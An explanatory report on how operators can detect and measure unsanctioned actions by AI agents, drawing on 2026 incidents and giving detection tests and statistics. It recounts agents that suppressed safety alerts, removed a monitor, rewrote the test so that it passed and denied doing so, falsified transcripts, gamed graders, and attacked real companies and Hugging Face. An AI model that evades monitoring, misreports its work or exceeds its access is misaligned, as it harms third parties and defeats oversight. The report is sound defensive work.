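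Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to bypass.

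Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer and asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July, a third alert flagged unusual account activity involving Artifactory. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. On 20 July, OpenAI determined that its agents were probably responsible.

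### No class exists for the event

If an alert fits no known category, the person on duty has to decide alone whether it matters, often while colleagues are waiting for results. That may have happened on 27 June, when the responders had found the message board but let the run continue. The technical report acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories.

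The false tip to the Philadelphia police showed a similar gap in a list of rules. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page had a police form for information on unsolved murders, and the model used it to claim that it had seen someone matching a description in the area. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. The invented company's class for external writes would have covered the tip, because that class doesn't depend on the type of request.

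An operator can look for missing incident classes in its closed alerts. A class is probably missing if the notes describe an agent doing something odd but the alert was closed as "not a security issue", with no class and no owner. The invented company adds a temporary class for unclassified agent events, and the duty lead must review each event within one working day. When the same kind of event comes up three times, the company writes a permanent class for it. This still depends on somebody noticing the event, and the temporary class will stop being useful if staff put every minor oddity in it.

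OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviours its staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list can initially cover only behaviours that somebody has already thought of, so it also needs a temporary class for behaviours not yet on it.

### The agent acts under a person's account

Most logs record which account made a request, not who or what was using the account. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. A service normally treats a request with a valid credential as the user's own, so the first requests made with these credentials may have looked like ordinary activity.

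The same confusion arises when employees let agents use their accounts. ITPro reports that in the Aembit survey, 68 per cent of organisations said they couldn't accurately tell agents' activity from people's, and just over half said agents at least occasionally inherit access originally meant for people or other systems. ITPro gives no sample size or exact question, and Aembit is a security vendor with an interest in the result. The 68 per cent figure is also self-reported, which makes it weaker evidence than a test of whether analysts could tell the two apart.

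When agents use employees' accounts, it can be hard to tell who made a change. For example, a change may appear under an employee's account while the employee is on holiday, and nobody can trace it to a particular program. Giving agents separate accounts removes most of this confusion, but an agent that finds another credential can use that instead of its own. OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, and within days its agents were using other people's credentials.

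### Monitoring leaves out training, evaluation or internal use

An operator may monitor its agents closely in one setting and hardly at all in another. Before July, OpenAI used monitors to check the reasoning and actions of agents in many of its most advanced training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding work. It did not run these monitors on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

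OpenAI had switched off other safeguards in those evaluations because a filter that blocks dangerous actions would hide what a model can do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts a person, since it doesn't affect the test result unless somebody intervenes.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the same incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which didn't happen on 27 June.

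In another case, monitoring of internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had given a small number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Its statement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, says that it could pause access because the use was limited and monitored. OpenAI then added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

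To look for this gap, the hypothetical company lists every setting in which its agents run, including trials of new models and experiments on developers' laptops. It notes when the log server last received records from each one. A blank or a date from last spring means that nobody is monitoring that setting.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold keeps costs down but leaves out weaker models. A similar rule at Anthropic would probably have excluded Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the police tip. Monitoring more models also helps less if their reasoning becomes harder to follow. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its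 new Astra model*.

### The agent can change the monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents, while doing ordinary coding work, had weakened the systems that monitor them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases step by step.

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' feedback in Slack and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor for this work stalled, the agent first decided that the instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent it had started agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts.

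The subagent emptied the lists of people who received alerts and allowed results to be saved only if alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out that the alerts had been disabled.

In the second case, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it said only to keep the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference version, and both agents took that as permission to remove it. They also replaced the test that checked for monitoring with one that passed only if monitoring was absent. The Astra agent reported that the work was done and, when the user asked directly, denied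 having removed the monitor.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates this second event to 6 October, while The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives that as the date OpenAI discovered it. Both could be right if OpenAI discovered it the day it happened.

OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no system stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring switched off, so OpenAI could see the agent but not the software.

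OpenAI couldn't explain the behaviour. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have what OpenAI calls "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". To find out, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation might give an agent the same coding task twice, with a safety monitor in the way the first time and an unimportant component the second. Removing the monitor more often would suggest a tendency to avoid monitoring, while carelessness would be the more likely explanation if the agent removed both equally often.

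Agents can also interfere with the records a monitor reads. During the Hugging Face incident, agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but either way an operator would be unwise to rely on a single copy.

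If a monitor that normally raises several alerts a day suddenly raises none, it may have stopped working, or its alerts may no longer reach anyone. Comparing the number of findings with the number of alerts staff received would have revealed the difference in the first October case. The invented company runs this comparison every hour. It also stores the monitor's settings and recipient list where no agent's account can change them, and requires someone outside the task to approve any change to monitoring code.

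A human reviewer could easily overlook the removal of one monitor in a 2,000-line change, especially if the coding agent that proposed it has also rewritten the test that would have failed. OpenAI has told Auto-Review, a second model that checks its coding agents' actions, specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get round security measures. More specific instructions may help, but Auto-Review still relies on a model's judgement. OpenAI's plan to automatically shut down any workload without an adequate case for its monitoring would be a stronger safeguard, as long as agents can't edit the system that enforces it.

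### The task succeeds, so nobody looks

The employee who gave the build-repair agent its task saw a working build and closed the ticket, with no reason to look for a nightly job. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, says in ITPro that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine.

Training can reward unapproved actions that go unnoticed. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without access to the original, although it could submit inputs and compare the outputs. The agent exploited a weakness in the set-up to reach the original and copied it into its answer. The automated grader compared results, found a perfect match and rewarded the agent, which made the model more likely to do the same again. OpenAI's later reviews found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed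 to the Hugging Face attack.

A company probably has this gap if every agent incident in its records began with a failure or a complaint. The obvious remedy is to review some successful sessions as well, but a random sample finds very little when incidents are rare. Suppose that 10 of the invented company's 10,000 daily sessions contain an unsanctioned action, and reviewers read 50 sessions a day. On average they will come across

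50 / 10,000 × 10 = 0.05 a day

or one every 20 days. The company does better by sampling only from the 500 daily sessions that touch one of its boundaries. If all 10 incidents are among these, the same 50 reviews find

50 / 500 × 10 = 1 a day

on average. The cost is that reviewers never see an unsanctioned action in a session that touched no known boundary, so the company takes five of the 50 from the remaining sessions.

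OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as the result. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce the incentive to cheat, although cheating is hard to distinguish from the legitimate shortcuts that OpenAI wants its agents to find.

### Nobody holds a full list of agents

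An operator can't monitor or stop an agent it doesn't know about. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the family of internal models involved. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model), which was getting little use. OpenAI had mobilised the whole company for the response, so a smaller operator may well need longer.

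The Salt Labs survey, also from a security vendor, suggests that many organisations couldn't reconstruct what their agents had done. Only 12.5 per cent of the more than 380 respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from the first instruction to the outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to find out what a particular agent had done the day before.

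The survey's best-known result needs more caution. 49.8 per cent of respondents said they had "confirmed or suspected" that an AI agent in their organisation took an action in the past 12 months that wasn't intended, expected or authorised. ITPro summarises this as half of enterprises having had to deal with unauthorised actions. But the question combines suspicions with confirmed events, and "not expected" could include harmless actions that somebody had approved. The figure is also a share of respondents, not a rate per agent or per task. And since so few respondents could trace their agents, some of those who answered no may have had incidents they never saw.

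One sign of an incomplete list is a key on the model provider's bill that nobody can match to an agent. The invented company compares its register with the provider's usage record every month. Suppose the register lists 380 agents, the usage record shows 360, and 342 appear in both. Together the lists contain 380 + 360 − 342 = 398 different agents. If an agent's absence from one list says nothing about its absence from the other, a standard estimate of the total is

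380 × 360 / 342 = 400

so about two agents are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is probably too low here, because an employee who doesn't register an agent may also pay for it through a personal account with another provider. The company therefore searches its software inventory and network logs as well, and disables any key without an owner after giving a week's notice.

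### The evidence sits with another company

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had accidentally left internet access available. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model guessed a password to that company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. In the other two, it found credentials in public code repositories and used them.

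Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model believed the sites were part of its test and that it stopped in all three cases. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm informed the affected AI laboratories in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian's reporting, adds that Irregular did so after learning of the Hugging Face breach. On that account, Google depended on its testing partner to find the incidents, and the partner looked only after a similar case elsewhere.

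The receiving side can have evidence of an unapproved action without recognizing it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from the day it arrived, but their email system had marked it as spam, and nothing identified the sender as an AI model. They found the original in the website's records after meeting Anthropic in October, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence for several days, and connected their investigations only when they compared credentials.

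A company has this gap if an outside firm runs or tests its agents and the contract gives the company no right to the records and sets no deadline for reporting unusual actions. Access to the records matters more, because the company can run its own detection rules on them, while a deadline helps only once the other firm has noticed something. Neither term helps an organisation that has no contract with the operator, as was true of the police.

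### How long detection takes

For the cases with usable dates, the delay from the first known action to discovery ranges from days to months.

| Event | First action | Discovery | Discoverer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave messages for one another in Artifactory | 12 May 2026 | Late May | An OpenAI team | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
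| The same attack, as OpenAI's own incident | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, after a security alert and contact with Hugging Face | Nine days |
| Agents at the UK AI Security Institute act against real targets | 25 July | 28 July | The institute's security monitoring | Three days |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | By late July | Irregular, which told Google | About 7 to 13 weeks |
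| An OpenAI model uploads a file to a public service | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | OpenAI | About seven months |
| OpenAI's agent suppresses safety alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | OpenAI | 17 days at most |

The 72-day figure for the police tip measures only the time Anthropic took to discover it. Police statements in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* confirm the dates of the tip and its discovery, and add that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, nine days after discovering the tip. The department's complaint about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" covers both periods, but most of the delay was in detection.

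TechRadar's four-month figure for Gemini runs until 18 September, when Google publicly confirmed the incident after a report in The Wall Street Journal. Google had known since late July. According to ETV Bharat, it saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, so the last seven weeks or so reflect Google's decision not to disclose it. The table leaves out the Medicare breach figure and Manifold's median because neither isolates the time to discovery.

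Eight rows are too few for a reliable average, and they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered or published. Still, the three shortest delays all involve attacks that security monitoring was likely to detect, because they produced strange network traffic or damaged systems. The police tip and the uploaded file did neither, and they took much longer to find. An unapproved chat membership is more like the police tip, so a company that relies on security monitoring alone will probably find it late.

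## Testing whether detection works

A lack of alerts may mean that agents did nothing unapproved, or that detection missed what they did. Suppose an agent at the invented company interferes with a log about once a quarter on average. If the rule for this catches 90 per cent of cases, there is still about a 41 per cent chance of a quarter without an alert, compared with 100 per cent if the rule is broken. A quarter without alerts is therefore only weak evidence that the rule works.

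*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked CISA to test them. At one, CISA's staff broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems, and the security team never flagged any of it. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt. Before the test, an absence of alerts would not have shown which organisation could detect an intrusion.

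The invented company tests its detection by planting harmless events, searching past records, holding drills with the people on call, and checking that its monitors and stop mechanisms still run.

### Planting harmless events

A planted event is a harmless action that a tester stages to look unsanctioned. A canary waits for an agent to touch it, while a planted event makes the detection system respond to something now. The company's procedure has five steps:

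1. Someone outside the detection team lists the events and gives each a random time, including nights and weekends. Reviewers, agents and detection software can't read the list.
2. A script carries out the events through the harness, under ordinary agents' accounts. It uses test channels and accounts that hold nothing of value, and outside services that have agreed to take part.
3. The tester checks the receiving system to confirm that each event happened, because a failed registration isn't a miss.
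4. An event counts as caught if a reviewer confirms it as an incident within one working day. If a rule raises an alert and the reviewer wrongly closes it, the event counts as missed.
5. The tester removes everything and marks the planted events so that they don't enter the incident figures.

The measure is recall. Over four weeks the company plants 60 unapproved enrolments, and reviewers confirm 51 of them, so recall is 51/60, or 85 per cent. Another 60 events might have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying recall:

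[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.85, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.829 ± 0.090, or about 74 to 92 per cent. For a perfect score of 60 out of 60, Wilson's formula gives 94 to 100 per cent, whereas a simpler formula would treat 100 per cent as certain. The company had assumed a recall of 90 per cent when it estimated its daily alerts. The test result is consistent with that figure, but also with a rule that misses a quarter of enrolments. With 240 planted events and the same recall, the interval would narrow to about 80 to 89 per cent.

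The total also hides large differences between kinds of enrolment.

| Planted enrolment | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Account in the company's directory | 7 | 7 |
| Account at an outside service | 8 | 2 |
| Channel or group membership | 15 | 15 |
| Delegated access | 15 | 13 |
| Client or device | 15 | 14 |

The company caught only two of the eight accounts at outside services (25 per cent), but 49 of the 52 other enrolments (94 per cent). If half of all real enrolments were at outside services, recall would be about 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.94, or 60 per cent. Eight events are too few to estimate recall at outside services precisely, since the confidence interval runs from 7 to 59 per cent, but they are enough to show that more test events should be planted there.

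Planted events may also be easier to catch than real ones. The tester will probably think of the same events as the person who wrote the detection rules. A script that plants an event makes a single call, while an agent may spread the same action over several commands. An agent's transcript also contains reasoning, which can mislead a monitor that reads it.

Anthropic found a clear case of this when it tested an offline monitor, which uses an AI model to read transcripts after the event, on a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In another incident, however, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had written about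 the harm it was causing, and flagged nothing when it read only the tool calls. The invented company therefore has its second model read each test transcript both with and without the reasoning, and counts a flag on either reading. This doubles the cost and will produce more false alerts.

Replaying transcripts of real incidents makes the test harder, although a monitor built after an incident has an advantage on that incident. Anthropic's newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents, but Anthropic had built them recently to detect that kind of escape. The October guidance also recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems. It limits the use of AI systems to cases where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA.

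### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

A search of past records looks for real events that live detection missed. The searcher chooses a period, lists every place that holds records from it, applies the current membership tests, and has a person confirm each finding. The basic measure is the number of confirmed incidents that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic began a review on 23 July to find out whether its own models had done anything similar. It selected the 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On the first day, it found transcripts that suggested Claude had done so, and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day.

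The three incidents involved six runs of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the firm that also ran Google's tests, built the environments. The instructions described a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

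In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials to the model, and the model used them to get into more of that company's systems. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that routinely examine new packages.

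Mythos 5 had to register an email address and a PyPI account before it could publish the package. Under the invented company's rules, both sign-ups would count as self-enrolment. The model started trying email providers at about action 85 and published the package at about action 1,400. If anybody had been monitoring the run live, a rule for sign-ups could have raised an alert more than 1,000 actions before publication.

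In the sixth run, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise. This was partly luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

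### The incident that the search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic came across a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model later broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

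The July search had relied on AI agents to look through the records because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The gap seems to have been in which transcripts the search covered, so reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have closed it. The number of runs searched doesn't show how many were left out, so measuring coverage requires a separate count, such as the model provider's usage record. The invented company checks that every session on the provider's record appears in its list of searched sessions.

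The fourth incident also moved the earliest known case back from April to January, so the affected party had gone more than half a year without a warning. Anthropic found the incident only because it had to collect the transcripts again for someone else. An operator can deliberately set up a second collection like this by having another team compile the records without the first team's list.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but it doesn't show how many milder cases there were. A scan for signs of internet access could also miss agents that leave each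 other messages inside the company's own network.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. A quick search is better at establishing what an agent did than why it did it. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs.

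METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The value of an empty result like this depends on whether the search would have found a case if one existed. The invented company tests this by hiding 20 known cases among the records before each search. If the search finds 18 of them and nothing else, the company has some evidence that few similar events exist, but no evidence about events unlike the 20.

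### Estimating what two searches missed

Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose the company looks for one week's unapproved installations and enrolments. A log search checks the harness log for calls that create something, and a list search checks the jobs, members and accounts that now exist in the receiving systems. The log search finds 40 events, the list search finds 30, and 20 events appear in both.

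The list search found 20 of the 40 events from the log search, or half. If it also found half of all the events, its 30 must be half the total, which is therefore 60. This is the same formula that the company used to estimate its number of unlisted agents:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different events, so they missed about 10 of the estimated 60. Even if the searches are independent, this estimate is rough because of chance. A common approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 50 to 70 for the total, so the searches could have missed anywhere from none to 20.

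The estimate is too low if both searches are more likely to find the same easy cases. Suppose there are 100 events, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each search finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each search | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |

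The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, which suggests that the searches missed eight events when they actually missed 34. Events that neither search can find, such as an account at an outside service that left no trace, don't affect the estimate, so the original result of 60 would be the same if another 40 of them existed. The estimate will be too high if the searches concentrate on different kinds of event, because they will find few events in common.

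Anthropic's figures show how the formula can mislead. The July search found three incidents, the wider search found four, and three appeared in both, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the wider search, and both searches looked for internet access.

If both searches rely on AI models, they may also share weaknesses. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that METR president Chris Painter told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is so much data. The company treats its estimate as a minimum and has a person carry out one of the two searches on a small sample.

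### Drills with the people on call

A good alert achieves little if the person who receives it doesn't know what to do. OpenAI's responders, for example, let a run continue after finding the agents' message board.

In a tabletop drill, staff talk through an invented incident. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes 60-minute role-play sessions run by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Google calls its version the "Wheel of Misfortune", and O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests basing the scenarios on real past incidents. A good scenario for agents makes staff choose between stopping an agent at once and watching it longer to learn what it is doing. It should also cover the following days. Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and recommends a short-term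 plan for containing the system in the meantime.

A live drill also tests the tools. Once a month, at a random hour, the company's drill leader has a test agent send invented customer records to a test site and ignore the first stop command. The leader doesn't tell the person on call that it is a drill. The company measures the time from the alert to the reply, and from the alert to the agent's last action. It also checks whether anybody saved the evidence before cleaning up.

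In one such drill, the alert arrives at 02:10, the duty lead replies at 02:19 and isolates the agent's machine at 02:41. But the agent also has a token for a separate cloud service, where a job keeps sending records until 03:25. Containment therefore takes 75 minutes, although the duty lead would have reported 31. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop discussed how isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can reach several tools and services.

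Drills can make a team look better than it is. Staff who expect one are more alert than usual, and the scenario often has an obvious right answer. The company therefore includes cases in which the early evidence suggests a harmless explanation, as it did for OpenAI's responders. A drill also begins with an alert, so it doesn't measure recall. When drills are frequent, somebody may dismiss a real alert as another exercise, so everyone at the company treats an alert as real until the drill leader ends the drill.

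### Checking that monitors and stop mechanisms still run

A detection rule that passed its test in March can fail in April because somebody renamed a log field. According to the National Law Review, the October practices recommend confirming that monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart after an incident. The invented company also tests them on a schedule, since they can break between incidents.

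Every hour, the harness sends one marked test event for each of the company's six main rules. If an event doesn't reach the reviewers' queue within ten minutes, a separate system phones the duty lead. The check must cover the whole route to the reviewers, because the agent that silenced OpenAI's alerts left the monitor running.

Testing six rules once an hour produces 6 × 24 × 7 = 1,008 test events a week. If 1,001 arrive, the success rate is 99.3 per cent, but if the seven missing events were consecutive tests of one rule, that rule was down for about seven hours. The company therefore records the longest gap for each rule as well as the overall rate. It also needs unmarked planted events, because the software might handle marked test events differently from real ones.

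To test the stop mechanisms, the company starts a test agent every week and lets it launch a background program and a scheduled job. The company orders the agent to stop in the middle of a task, because an idle agent would stop easily and the test would show very little. It then measures the time from the order to the agent's last action and lists anything still running.

The test also covers the command the agent uses to abandon a task. In Anthropic's January incident, the model tried to give up eight times, and a misconfigured harness prevented it each time. Trying the command once before the run would probably have exposed the fault.

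The test also continues after the first successful block. Anthropic applied the classifier from its coding product's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, to the Mythos 5 transcript. The classifier would have denied 66 per cent of the actions. In a limited number of reruns, though, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block and was blocked again. The company's tester therefore has the test agent try several other routes after the first refusal.

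### An acceptance list

Somebody outside the detection team should decide whether detection works well enough. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend regular validation by expert third parties, partly to avoid a "false sense of security". Johnson reports that critics want AI companies to use established security firms instead of relying on a few small research organisations such as METR. For the invented company, a reviewer with access to the records and no stake in the result would be enough. The pass marks below are judgements, and a company whose agents handle payments should set stricter ones.

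| Check | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysts apply the classes in the same way | Two analysts' separate labels for 100 past events | Kappa of at least 0.7 |
| 2. The approval register is current | 50 random entries, checked with their approvers | At least 48 still apply |
| 3. Records arrive from every setting in which agents run | Time of the latest record from each setting in use | None more than an hour old |
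| 4. Detection catches planted events | 60 planted enrolments and 60 planted installations | Lower end of the 95 per cent interval at least 70 per cent for each class |
| 5. No subtype is a blind spot | The same results, by subtype | At least half caught in each |
| 6. Searches of past records are complete | Searched sessions, compared with the provider's usage record; 20 hidden cases | Every session covered; at least 18 cases found |
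| 7. Staff can contain an agent at night | The last three live drills | Last action within 60 minutes of the alert |
| 8. Monitors and stop mechanisms run | A month of test events and weekly stop tests | No gap over two hours; nothing left running |

The company passes the first check with a kappa of 0.75, and its enrolments pass the fourth with a lower end of 74 per cent. It fails the fifth because of the accounts at outside services, the seventh because of the 75-minute drill, and the eighth because of the seven-hour gap. It can fix the seventh by revoking an agent's tokens automatically when it isolates the machine, and the eighth by repairing the rule. The outside accounts are harder to fix, and until the company has a better signal, it should block sign-up pages at its network gateway and let agents through only when somebody has approved the account.
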